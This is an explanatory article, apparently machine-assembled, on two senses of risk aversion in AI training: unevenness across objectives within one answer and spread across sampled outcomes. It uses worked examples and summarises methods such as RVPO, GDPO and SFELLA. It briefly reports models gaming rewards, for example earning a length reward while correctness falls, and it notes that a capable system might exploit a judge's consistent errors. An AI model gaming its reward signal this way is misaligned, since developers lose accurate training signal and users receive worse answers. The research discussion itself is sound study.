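# Risk aversion across objectives and across outcomes in AI decision-making

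## What is the difference between spread across objectives and spread across outcomes?

In economics and decision theory, risk aversion is a preference for results that vary less, even if their average is somewhat lower. Someone who takes a certain £4 over a coin flip between £10 and nothing is risk-averse, because the flip is worth £5 on average. Engineers can give an AI system the same preference by changing the score it learns to maximise. They might lower the score when results vary from one occasion to the next, or count only the worst results.

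In research on language models, "risk aversion" can also mean a dislike of unevenness within a single result, such as medical advice that is very accurate but rather unsafe. This unevenness doesn't depend on chance, so it would remain even if the system gave the same advice every time. The two kinds of risk aversion look similar when written down and address similar complaints, but they can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as a coin-toss example with a few small numbers can show.

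### The score table

Suppose a language model answers patients' medical questions, and a doctor gives each answer two marks out of ten, one for accuracy and one for safety. Accuracy and safety are the objectives, meaning the things on which the system is scored. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies, and each possible reply is an outcome. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do. For a language model, the policy is the trained model itself. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up in which this policy gives each possible response to a prompt some probability.

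Say a patient asks what to take for a headache, and the assistant has two equally likely replies. One names the right drug and dose but never asks about the patient's other medicines. The other is vague, partly out of date and mostly harmless. With a row for each outcome and a column for each objective, the doctor's marks make a score table:

| Outcome | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Precise reply | 9 | 3 |
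| Vague reply | 2 | 6 |

Spread across objectives is the difference among the scores within one row, which are 9 and 3 for the precise reply and 2 and 6 for the vague one. Spread across outcomes is the difference between the rows. To measure it, one must first reduce each row to a single number, which researchers call aggregation. The rows come to 6 and 4 if one takes the mean, and 3 and 2 if one takes the minimum, so the size of the spread across outcomes depends partly on how one combines the objectives.

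Real medical assistants are uneven too. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on training language models for health questions, reports results on five axes of the HealthBench benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an off-the-shelf system averaged about 0.74 on following instructions, 0.64 on accuracy and only 0.23 on awareness of context. Both kinds of caution depend on which low marks fall in the same answer, but these figures don't show that because each one averages a single axis over many questions.

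### Three policies and a coin

The two kinds of spread are easier to tell apart in policies that show only one of them. The objectives are still accuracy and safety, and a fair coin decides the outcome. The Alternating policy scores 10 out of 10 for accuracy and 0 for safety on heads, and the reverse on tails. All-or-nothing scores 10 on both objectives on heads and 0 on both on tails. Steady scores 4 on both, whichever way the coin lands.

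| Policy | Heads (accuracy, safety) | Tails (accuracy, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| All-or-nothing | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Steady | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

The ordinary way to compare gambles is by expectation, the average that weights each result by its probability. If a score X takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

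The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, people should assign a number to how much they value each result, then choose the option with the highest expected value of that number. Here, that number is the mean of each row. Alternating has row means of 5 and 5, so its expected mean is 5. All-or-nothing has row means of 10 and 0, and its expected mean is also 5. Steady's expected mean is 4. A risk-neutral designer, who cares only about the average, would be indifferent between Alternating and All-or-nothing and would rank Steady last.

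Now suppose the designer thinks an answer is only as good as its worst mark. This view is defensible for medical advice, since flawless pharmacology doesn't help a patient whom the drug will harm. The designer takes the minimum of each row and averages the minimums over the coin flip. Alternating has a zero in both rows, so it drops to 0. All-or-nothing has minimums of 10 and 0, which average to 5. Steady stays at 4.

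A designer who worries about bad days would leave the row means alone and change how the rows combine. A common tool for this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Say ten answers score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Their plain average is 6.6. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two worst scores, which is 2. At α = 0.1 it is the worst score, 1, and at α = 1 it is the plain average, so a smaller α is more cautious. The measure comes from finance, and Rockafellar and Uryasev list mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Investors apply it to losses and try to make it small. Higher scores are better, so here CVaR averages the lowest scores and the aim is to raise that average.

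With a fair coin and α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is whichever side of the coin is worse. For Alternating, the two sides are equally good by the mean, so its CVaR is 5. For All-or-nothing, the worse side is tails, so its CVaR is 0. Steady's is still 4.

| Rule | Alternating | All-or-nothing | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mean | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR of the mean, α = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

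The expected minimum ranks All-or-nothing first, Steady second and Alternating third, and CVaR reverses that order. The expected minimum departs from plain averaging when combining objectives, while CVaR does so when combining outcomes.

The reversal does not depend on setting α = 0.5. Alternating has a CVaR of 5 at every α. All-or-nothing has a CVaR of 0 until α passes one half. Its CVaR then rises as some of the good outcomes enter the average, but equals Steady's only at α = 5/6, so the order under CVaR is the same for every α below 5/6. If Steady scored (5, 5) instead of (4, 4), however, it would tie for first place under both cautious rules, and the two orders would no longer be strict opposites.

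Under both Alternating and All-or-nothing, accuracy is 10 or 0 with equal chances, and so is safety. Somebody who saw the full distribution of each score separately could not tell the two policies apart, because they differ only in which accuracy and safety scores occur together.

### When to combine the objectives

The expected minimum takes the minimum within each row, then averages those minimums. Averaging the columns first would give Alternating a 5 for accuracy and a 5 for safety. The minimum of those is 5, so the policy's score would not reflect the imbalance between accuracy and safety within each row.

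*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) separates these two procedures. Expected scalarised return (ESR) aggregates the objectives within each outcome and then averages over outcomes, while scalarised expected return (SER) averages each objective over outcomes and then aggregates the averages. In the survey's example, which is close to the one above, one action gives a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chances, another gives (1, 1) for certain, and the aggregation multiplies the two objectives together. If we ignore the survey's discounting of later rewards, the gamble is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under SER, and the certain reward is worth 1. Under ESR the certain reward is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth 0 because one of the factors is always zero.

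Roijers and colleagues think SER suits a policy that the same person uses many times, so that the rewards add up, and ESR suits a policy used for a different person each time. In their drug treatment example, a policy might give one patient full relief with the worst side effects and the next patient few side effects with hardly any relief. The averages over patients could look excellent even though every patient had reason to complain. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) makes the same case for ESR where the aggregation reflects risk or fairness, and adds a third option of aggregating at every time step and then adding up the results. What counts as one row of the table is therefore a choice. For a medical assistant, the natural row is one complete answer to one patient, and the expected minimum and the CVaR of the mean both start from such rows.

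### An older version of the same choice

In economics, Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a new type of risk aversion that exists only when a decision has several attributes. Someone with this risk aversion would rather get some of the best and some of the worst than take a chance on all of the best or all of the worst, so they would choose Alternating over All-or-nothing. Richard also showed that adding up separate values for each attribute cannot represent this preference. Because the columns are identical, any such sum is the same for Alternating and All-or-nothing.

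Beccacece (2024), in *Multivariate risk attitude*, compares this type of aversion with the more familiar refusal of fair bets, using the example of a plant disease that kills trees. The two attributes are the fraction of trees that are healthy and the fraction that are sick but alive; the rest are dead. Under the first treatment policy, half the trees die, and a coin flip determines whether the survivors are all healthy or all sick. Under the second, every tree survives on heads, half of them healthy and half sick, and every tree dies on tails. Beccacece gives two decision-makers different utility functions. The one who refuses every fair bet picks the second policy, while the one with Richard's aversion picks the first, under which half the trees are certain to die.

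Both decision-makers are risk-averse in a standard textbook sense, so the term is ambiguous. Their full rankings are not exact opposites, though. When Beccacece adds a policy that leaves a quarter of the trees healthy and a quarter sick for certain, the decision-maker who refuses fair bets ranks it first and the other ranks it in the middle. This sure option has the same expected result as the two gambles, whereas choosing Steady means giving up a point of expected result.

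### Variance and concave functions

CVaR is a fairly recent way to be cautious about outcomes. Variance, an older measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. A score that is 10 or 0 on the toss of a coin has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, because both values lie 5 away from the mean. Each row of Alternating has a variance of 25 across its two objectives, but its row means have no variance. All-or-nothing has no variance within its rows and a variance of 25 between its row means. Steady has neither kind of variance. A designer who wants to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average therefore has to specify which variance. If the penalty is more than 0.04 points per unit of variance, subtracting the variance across objectives puts Alternating below Steady, and subtracting the variance across outcomes puts All-or-nothing below Steady.

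The traditional account in economics explains risk aversion by the shape of a person's utility function, which measures how much a result is worth to them. A person is risk averse if their utility function is concave, meaning that utility rises with the score but more and more slowly. The square root is one such function. The square roots of 0, 5 and 10 are 0, about 2.24 and about 3.16, so going from 5 to 10 adds about 0.9 while going from 5 to 0 loses about 2.2. A person with this utility function would therefore prefer a certain 5 to a coin flip between 10 and 0. The coin flip has an expected utility of about 1.58, the same as a certain score of 2.5. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* gives the example of a fifty-fifty bet to win or lose £5,000. The bet is fair in money, but a person for whom each extra pound matters less than the last will turn it down.

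If the designer applies the square root to each policy's row means and then takes the expectation, Alternating gets 2.24, Steady gets 2 and All-or-nothing gets 1.58. CVaR ranks the policies in the same order.

The two tools express different reasons for caution, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, so the chance of getting it is worth nothing to them. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum before taking any chances. A concave function fits the first drinker, while CVaR is closer to the second because it leaves the scores unchanged and is cautious only in that it counts just the worst outcomes.

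### How language models come to maximise an average

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The most relevant version here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train an existing language model further on examples of the kind of text they want. Second, the model writes pairs of answers to various prompts, people mark which answer in each pair they prefer, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. For instance, an answer that scores one point higher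 is preferred about 73% of the time. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the expected score. A penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step keeps the language model from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly.

Standard RLHF is risk-neutral because it maximizes expected reward. Developers often have several reward signals, such as one for correctness and one for format, and they commonly average those too. Averaging over both objectives and outcomes gives the expected mean from the coin example, under which Alternating and All-or-nothing tie.

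Researchers have criticised both averages for letting good results offset bad ones. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object that strong performance on one objective can offset a critical failure on another within the same answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object that when developers limit only the expected harm, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. RVPO, short for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, therefore penalises spread across objectives. Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, instead addresses spread across outcomes.

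Both kinds of penalty are called "risk-sensitive". Montero and colleagues use the term in their title, and Liu and colleagues call CVaR a risk-sensitive criterion. Montero and colleagues explain in their abstract that they penalise variance between objectives, and later that they measure it "across objectives, not across rollouts", a rollout being one sampled answer. Jiang and colleagues use the same label for a method that favours spread across a model's sampled answers. It moves the target from the average reward towards the highest one, so that the model tries a wider range of solutions to mathematics problems. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which spread a method concerns, or whether the method discourages it.

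Deciding which penalty a developer should want is harder than telling the two apart. It depends partly on how each penalty works during training and what happened when researchers tried it. It also depends on the mathematics, because the formulas are similar enough to raise the question of whether they are equivalent, and on whether an agent can hold either aversion without contradicting itself. Finally, caution would matter most when the scores may be several imperfect estimates of a single goal, when a capable system may optimise hard enough to exploit the errors in them, and when the bad outcome may be a catastrophe, after which there are no further outcomes to average over.

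## How can a system be trained to avoid uneven scores within one output?

RVPO, Apple's method for penalising uneven scores across objectives, changes one step of an existing training procedure. Montero and colleagues kept the rest, including scoring each answer relative to other answers to the same question. This relative scoring greatly affects what the penalty can do.

### Marking answers against each other

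Whether a reward of 7 is good depends on the question, so training compares it with a baseline. Some methods use a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how large the change is.

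When there are several objectives, developers usually add up the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Montero and colleagues object that a reward with a wide range then dominates a pass-or-fail reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different totals. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers in the group. If the answers total 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer has now passed both tests instead of one.

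Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each objective before adding. If an answer scores R on some objective, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ on that objective, the standardised score is

Z = (R − μ) / σ

An answer with Z = 1 scores one standard deviation above the group's average on that objective. In the two-answer example, GDPO's advantages are twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2 as when they are 0 and 1.

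This helped in experiments by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. When they trained a small model to call software tools, 80.7% of its outputs had the correct format under GDPO, compared with 76.3% under GRPO. Results were mixed in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026). GDPO had higher held-out accuracy than GRPO with three rewards (0.446 versus 0.397), but GRPO was level or slightly ahead with four.

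Standardising puts the objectives on the same scale, but GDPO still adds up the scores, so a good score can offset a bad one. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a patient's question, of which five are accurate, five are complete and eight are safe. After standardising, an answer scores 1 for accuracy if it is accurate and −1 if it isn't, and completeness is scored the same way. Because most of the answers are safe, a safe answer scores only 0.5 for safety, while an unsafe one scores −2.

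| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Accurate and complete, but unsafe | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Safe, but inaccurate and incomplete | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The group's average is 0, so GDPO would leave the unsafe answer about as likely as before and make the safe but poor answer less likely. Montero and colleagues call this constraint neglect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in training with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. *GD²PO* (2026) argues that GDPO still adds the scores into a single number in the end, which guides training poorly when the objectives conflict.

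### Weights and gates

Giving more weight to a neglected objective, the obvious remedy for uneven scores, may have little effect. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on competition mathematics, rewarding them for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, and one model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell. With a larger model, the researchers gave correctness relatively more weight by cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, but this barely changed how often answers ran over the limit.

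A gate that gave the length reward only if the answer was correct worked better. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate therefore shifted priority from length to accuracy rather than improving both.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a harsher gate, which gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers groups of criteria that count only if the answer meets every one. In both designs, somebody must decide in advance which criteria are essential or belong together. A gate that sets the reward to zero also gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure, so training doesn't favor the near miss.

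### Replacing the average with a soft minimum

RVPO needs no list of essential criteria. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt.
2. Judges or automatic checks score every answer on every objective.
3. The algorithm standardises each objective within the group, as in GDPO.
4. It reduces each answer's standardised scores to one number by SoftMin, where GDPO would take the mean.
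5. It rescales these numbers across the whole batch of prompts and updates the model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

For M objectives with standardised scores Z₁ to Z_M,

SoftMin = −(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M]

The exponentials make low scores count much more than high ones, and the logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. Montero and colleagues call k the risk coefficient. SoftMin approaches the mean as k approaches zero, and the minimum as k grows. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, uses the same formula apart from a constant. In finance, the formula is applied to outcomes instead of objectives and is called the entropic risk measure.

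The unsafe answer above has standardised scores of (1, 1, −2). Its mean is 0, but its SoftMin is about −1.00 at k = 1 and −1.45 at k = 2. The safe but poor answer has a SoftMin of −0.70 at k = 1, so it now ranks above the unsafe one. The score of the answer that passes everything falls only from 0.83 to 0.80.

How much does each objective matter to the result? If Z_j rises slightly, SoftMin rises by a fraction w_j of that amount, where

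w_j = e^(−kZ_j) / (e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))

These weights add up to 1. For the unsafe answer at k = 1, safety gets about 91% of the weight and the other two objectives get about 4.5% each. Safety gets 69% at k = 0.5 and more than 99% at k = 2. In the medical experiments, k rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, so the method began fairly close to an average and ended close to a pure minimum for an answer as lopsided as this one.

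The word "variance" in RVPO's name comes from an approximation. When the scores are close together or k is small, SoftMin is roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance across objectives. The scores (1, 1, −2) have a variance of 2, so the approximation gives −1 at k = 1, which is nearly exact, and −2 at k = 2, where the true value is −1.45. At k = 3 it gives −3, but SoftMin can never fall below the lowest score, which here is −2.

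Montero and colleagues also tested RVPO-explicit, a version that directly subtracts β times the variance of an answer's scores. This penalty has no upper limit, and it can lower the answer's total when one of its good scores improves.

### What happened in training

The main experiments used medical questions and open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each of the about 20,000 training prompts had its own rubric of 5 to 17 criteria. The model being trained wrote 16 answers per prompt, and a second language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer met each criterion. Training ran for 300 steps.

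Montero and colleagues ran each method five times at each size with different random seeds. Every 50 steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage, and tested it on all 5,000 questions of the HealthBench benchmark. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint, then at its last.

| Method | 3B: best, final | 7B: best, final | 14B: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
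| GRPO, one overall mark from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Pure minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| RVPO-explicit, β = 1 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| RVPO, k from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

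These figures come from the October 2026 version. They replace earlier ones still in circulation, such as the 0.261 for RVPO and 0.215 for GDPO on Apple's page about the method.

RVPO beats GDPO in every column. At the best checkpoint, its lead is negligible for the smallest model but clearer at 14B, where RVPO scored 0.254 (standard deviation 0.017 across seeds) and GDPO scored 0.207 (standard deviation 0.032). RVPO's lead over the other methods is smaller. At 14B, the pure minimum scored 0.243 and GRPO with a single overall mark scored 0.242, both less than one standard deviation below RVPO's score.

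The methods differed more after their peak. Most got worse, some drastically, as training went on. GDPO's final score at 14B was 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.084, as would happen if four runs had fallen to zero and the fifth had stayed at 0.21. RVPO finished at 0.217 with a standard deviation of 0.044. RVPO's main benefit in these experiments may therefore be that it makes a collapse less likely, and anyone who tests regularly and keeps the best checkpoint would gain less from it. At 7B, RVPO-explicit and GRPO with a single overall mark both finished slightly ahead of RVPO.

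The models' answers also may not have become more even. HealthBench's overall score is an average over criteria, so it can rise even if the spread within each answer stays the same. The scores by axis are more suggestive. At 7B, GDPO averaged 43.1% on communication quality and 12.3% on completeness. In single runs at that size, RVPO did better than GDPO on completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but worse on communication quality and instruction following. This is the trade one would expect from a soft minimum, though averages by axis don't show how even each answer was.

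#### Choosing k

Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k by training one 7B model with each setting and comparing the models' HealthBench scores. They favoured a high final score over a high peak. They had no separate set of questions for testing the chosen setting, though they used it unchanged for the 3B and 14B models.

| k | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
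| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| Rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

Scores did not vary smoothly across the schedules. The last two schedules differ only in where they start, yet one finished with the highest score in the sweep and the other at zero. Probably the method is very sensitive to k and single runs are also very noisy. The winning schedule scored 0.204 at the end of its selection run but averaged 0.152 over five seeds, which is consistent with luck having helped it win. The sweep over β for the explicit variance penalty was also erratic.

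One comparison from the same set of runs suggests a simpler explanation for part of RVPO's advantage. The rubrics label some criteria essential and others optional, with weights such as 1.0 and 0.3. In their usual form, GDPO and RVPO multiply each pass-or-fail score by its weight and then standardise it, which cancels the weight, so optional criteria count as much as essential ones. Applying the weights after standardising raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. GDPO's original low score may therefore have come less from averaging than from losing the weights. One run per setting isn't enough to tell, so the comparison is worth repeating with more seeds.

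#### Tool calling and science questions

In a second set of experiments, models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools. They received only two rewards, one for choosing the right tool and arguments and one for following the required format. Plain GRPO made little progress on format until step 25 because the larger correctness reward dominated. GDPO began improving earlier but levelled off before its outputs fully complied. RVPO, with k fixed at 1, reached full compliance faster and with less variation between runs.

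This made almost no difference to the models' performance on a standard tool-calling benchmark. Averaged over five runs, GDPO and RVPO both scored 71.9% with the smaller model. With the larger model, GDPO scored 80.7% and RVPO scored 80.4%. The methods also scored about the same on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, though each was run only once.

#### A judge that makes mistakes

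A method that concentrates on the lowest score may put extra weight on a judge's error. To test this, Montero and colleagues took the criterion on which their 3B models were reliably weakest and randomly flipped its pass-or-fail verdict half the time, so that the verdict carried no information. A pure minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.19 times. With a harsh judge, which turned a quarter of the passes into fails, the figures were 1.17 and 1.06.

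Neither rule detects unreliable criteria, but a soft minimum spreads its weight across more criteria, so an unreliable one affects it less. The corrupted runs differed from clean ones by at most 0.008 on HealthBench, which is too small a difference to detect with five seeds. However, these errors were random, so a model couldn't learn to exploit them as it might a judge's consistent weakness.

### Failures that the whole group shares

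Standardising scores within a group removes any failure that all the answers share from the training signal. If every answer is equally unsafe, each is average for safety and gets a standardised safety score of 0. The update then depends only on accuracy and completeness, and training can keep making the unsafe answers more accurate.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls a group "silent" when all its answers get the same reward, and points out that no group size helps if the model always fails. If the model meets a criterion 5% of the time, every answer will still fail it in about 44% of groups of 16. Similarly, if one answer in a thousand is dangerous, more than 98% of these groups contain no dangerous answer and therefore no information about the danger.

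In this example, SoftMin's extra pressure against unsafe answers weakens as they become more common, and total silence is the extreme case. When two of the ten answers were unsafe, being unsafe lowered the score of an accurate and complete answer from 0.80 to −1.00 under SoftMin. That drop of 1.80 is more than double the drop of 0.83 under the mean. If nine of the ten answers are unsafe instead, an unsafe answer scores only −0.33 for safety because it is nearly typical, and the one safe answer scores 3. Being unsafe then lowers the overall score by 1.00 under SoftMin at k = 1 and by 1.11 under the mean, so SoftMin adds no pressure against the failure when it is this common.

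The corruption test gives weak evidence of the same thing. Before any corruption, the criterion on which the models were weakest got 1.009 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 0.92 times under the pure minimum. RVPO responds to answers that are unusually bad on some objective compared with the model's other answers to the same prompt, not to the objective on which the model is worst overall. This is the wrong comparison for a developer whose model almost always leaves out a safety warning, because most of the other answers leave it out too.

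RVPO's other limit is that it is risk-neutral across sampled answers, because SoftMin reduces each answer to one number and training raises the average of those numbers. The All-or-nothing policy, which scores 10 on both objectives or 0 on both, has no spread within any answer. SoftMin therefore equals the mean for each answer at every k, and RVPO does not penalise the policy. RVPO resembles the expected minimum from the coin example, which ranked All-or-nothing first, but uses a softer minimum.

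### Bending each objective before adding

RVPO had predecessors outside language models. One, published in 2022, is SFELLA, short for split-function exponential log-loss aversion. Its designers wanted an agent that would avoid a large loss on any objective without giving up on gains altogether. They transform each objective's score x by

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

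and add up the results. A score of 2 becomes 1.10 and a score of −2 becomes −6.39. An option that scores 2 on one objective and −2 on another therefore totals −5.29, much worse than doing nothing and scoring 0 on both.

An earlier function called MORE uses −e^(−x) for both negative and positive scores. It penalizes losses in the same way as SFELLA but barely rises once a score is well above zero. If x goes from 5 to 50, MORE increases by less than 0.01, while SFELLA increases by more than 2. For fixed scores, MORE ranks any two rows of scores in the same order as SoftMin at k = 1, because SoftMin averages the same exponentials and then takes a logarithm, which doesn't change the order.

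MORE and SoftMin differ once chance is involved. When MORE is applied to each outcome and the results are averaged, Alternating and All-or-nothing tie, as they do under any rule that adds up separate values for each objective. SoftMin, also averaged over outcomes, gives All-or-nothing 5 and Alternating about 0.69.

Another alternative, thresholded lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives instead of combining them. The agent first tries to raise its safety score to a threshold, and compares performance only between options that do equally well on that first step. This works well if the threshold is right, but the agent ignores safety gains above the threshold and gives little weight to performance when safety is below it.

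#### The Breakable Bottles task

SFELLA's designers compared these rules in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of tiles. In one, Breakable Bottles, an agent fetches bottles from one end of a five-tile corridor and must deliver two at the other end. It can carry two at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends, and a dropped bottle breaks. The agent gets 25 points per delivery and loses a point for every step. A separate safety objective penalises bottles on the floor. The designers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that deducted 50 points for each bottle left on the floor at the end.

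After 5,000 practice episodes, SFELLA and the threshold rule did about equally well, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes during training. In some runs, the threshold agent's performance stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. While the agent was still exploring at random, any attempt to finish the delivery carried too great a risk of breaking the safety threshold, so it had little incentive to try.

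The designers also multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. They had predicted that a smooth function would handle this better than a threshold tuned to one scale, but the results were mixed. When they rescaled the safety objective, SFELLA did better than the threshold rule in 5 of 16 comparisons and worse in 2. It performed poorly in Breakable Bottles when the safety penalty was 100 times larger, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing task, even with the original rewards.

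This isn't surprising, since how sharply f curves depends on the units of the scores. A loss of 0.01 lies where f is almost straight, while a loss of 10 becomes about −22,000. f was designed for scores mostly between −3 and 3, which is roughly the range that RVPO's standardising produces. But standardising also removes the fixed zero point that f relies on, so the scores no longer show when all the options are bad.

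In another test, agents had to maintain supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When gold was most valuable, SFELLA's agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while MORE's agent spent 40. In exchange, SFELLA's agent ended up slightly short of food and drink. Whether that is better depends on what the objectives represent. A small shortfall in drink may be acceptable for a lot of gold, but a designer may not want to accept a small loss of safety for a similar gain.

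#### Expected or realised returns

In these experiments the agent applied f to its Q-values, its running estimates of the total it can expect on each objective after taking a given action. It therefore averaged over chance before applying f, an order called scalarised expected return (SER). RVPO instead works answer by answer. An action with a 10% chance of losing 1 point and no other effect has an expected value of −0.1, which f turns into about −0.105. If the agent applied f to each possible result and then averaged, the same gamble would be worth −0.172.

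SFELLA's loss aversion is therefore an aversion to a low average on any one objective. In Breakable Bottles, where the danger comes from chance, the agent responds to the expected breakage, not the worst case. It would also treat Alternating as harmless, because the expected scores there are 5 and 5. One of the designers has suggested transforming each reward as it arrives. This would be more cautious because bad moments could no longer average out, but the designer says that agents then learn more slowly.

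### Minimums over groups of people and over training pairs

The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which resembles RVPO only superficially. The method addresses disagreement between people about what makes a good answer. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's preferences, so a large group's preferences can override a small group's. In an experiment that mixed two simulated groups of users in a ratio of 10 to 1, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

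MaxMin-RLHF sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step, it finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model in that cluster's favour. On one dataset, its answers beat those of the original 7-billion-parameter model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. Training on the lopsided 10-to-1 data gave win rates of 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 simulated all the users, so the experiment shows that the method can find and protect a minority when the groups differ cleanly, which real groups may not.

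Here the minimum is taken over each group's average reward. A model that delighted one group and annoyed the other on half of all prompts, and did the opposite on the rest, could give both groups a good average and so score well. This method may be acceptable if the aim is fairness between groups over many conversations, but it does not prevent a single answer from being accurate but unsafe.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also takes the minimum of the scores within each answer, but before training starts. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each turn in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies and a judge scores them for practical help and for emotional quality. The replies are ranked by the lower of their two scores, and the top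 and bottom replies become the preferred and rejected answers for an otherwise unchanged DPO procedure.

Tu and colleagues report the lower of the two scores in each reply, which the HealthBench results omit. In emotional-support conversations, this lower score averaged 0.37 before training and 0.64 after, and the gap between the two scores shrank from 0.26 to 0.16. In price negotiations, where the starting model was already fairly balanced, the lower score rose only from 0.583 to 0.657.

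The benefit also depended on how the starting model behaved later in a conversation. In simulated support sessions, the starting model became terser and colder with each turn, and MINT kept a clear lead over ten turns. In simulated negotiations, MINT's lead was 0.077 on the first turn but practically zero when averaged over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the correction from selecting by the minimum is roughly proportional to the existing imbalance.

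The same judge, a small Llama model, chose the training pairs and scored the final replies, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. The comparisons are also only with the models before training, so they don't show how much using the minimum itself contributes. Comparing MINT with the same training on pairs chosen by the sum of the two scores would help show this.

### Adding up the chances of being good enough

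Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum and change what goes into it. They first choose a reference answer that counts as good enough. If r is the reward of a new answer and r_ref that of the reference, the transformed reward is

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

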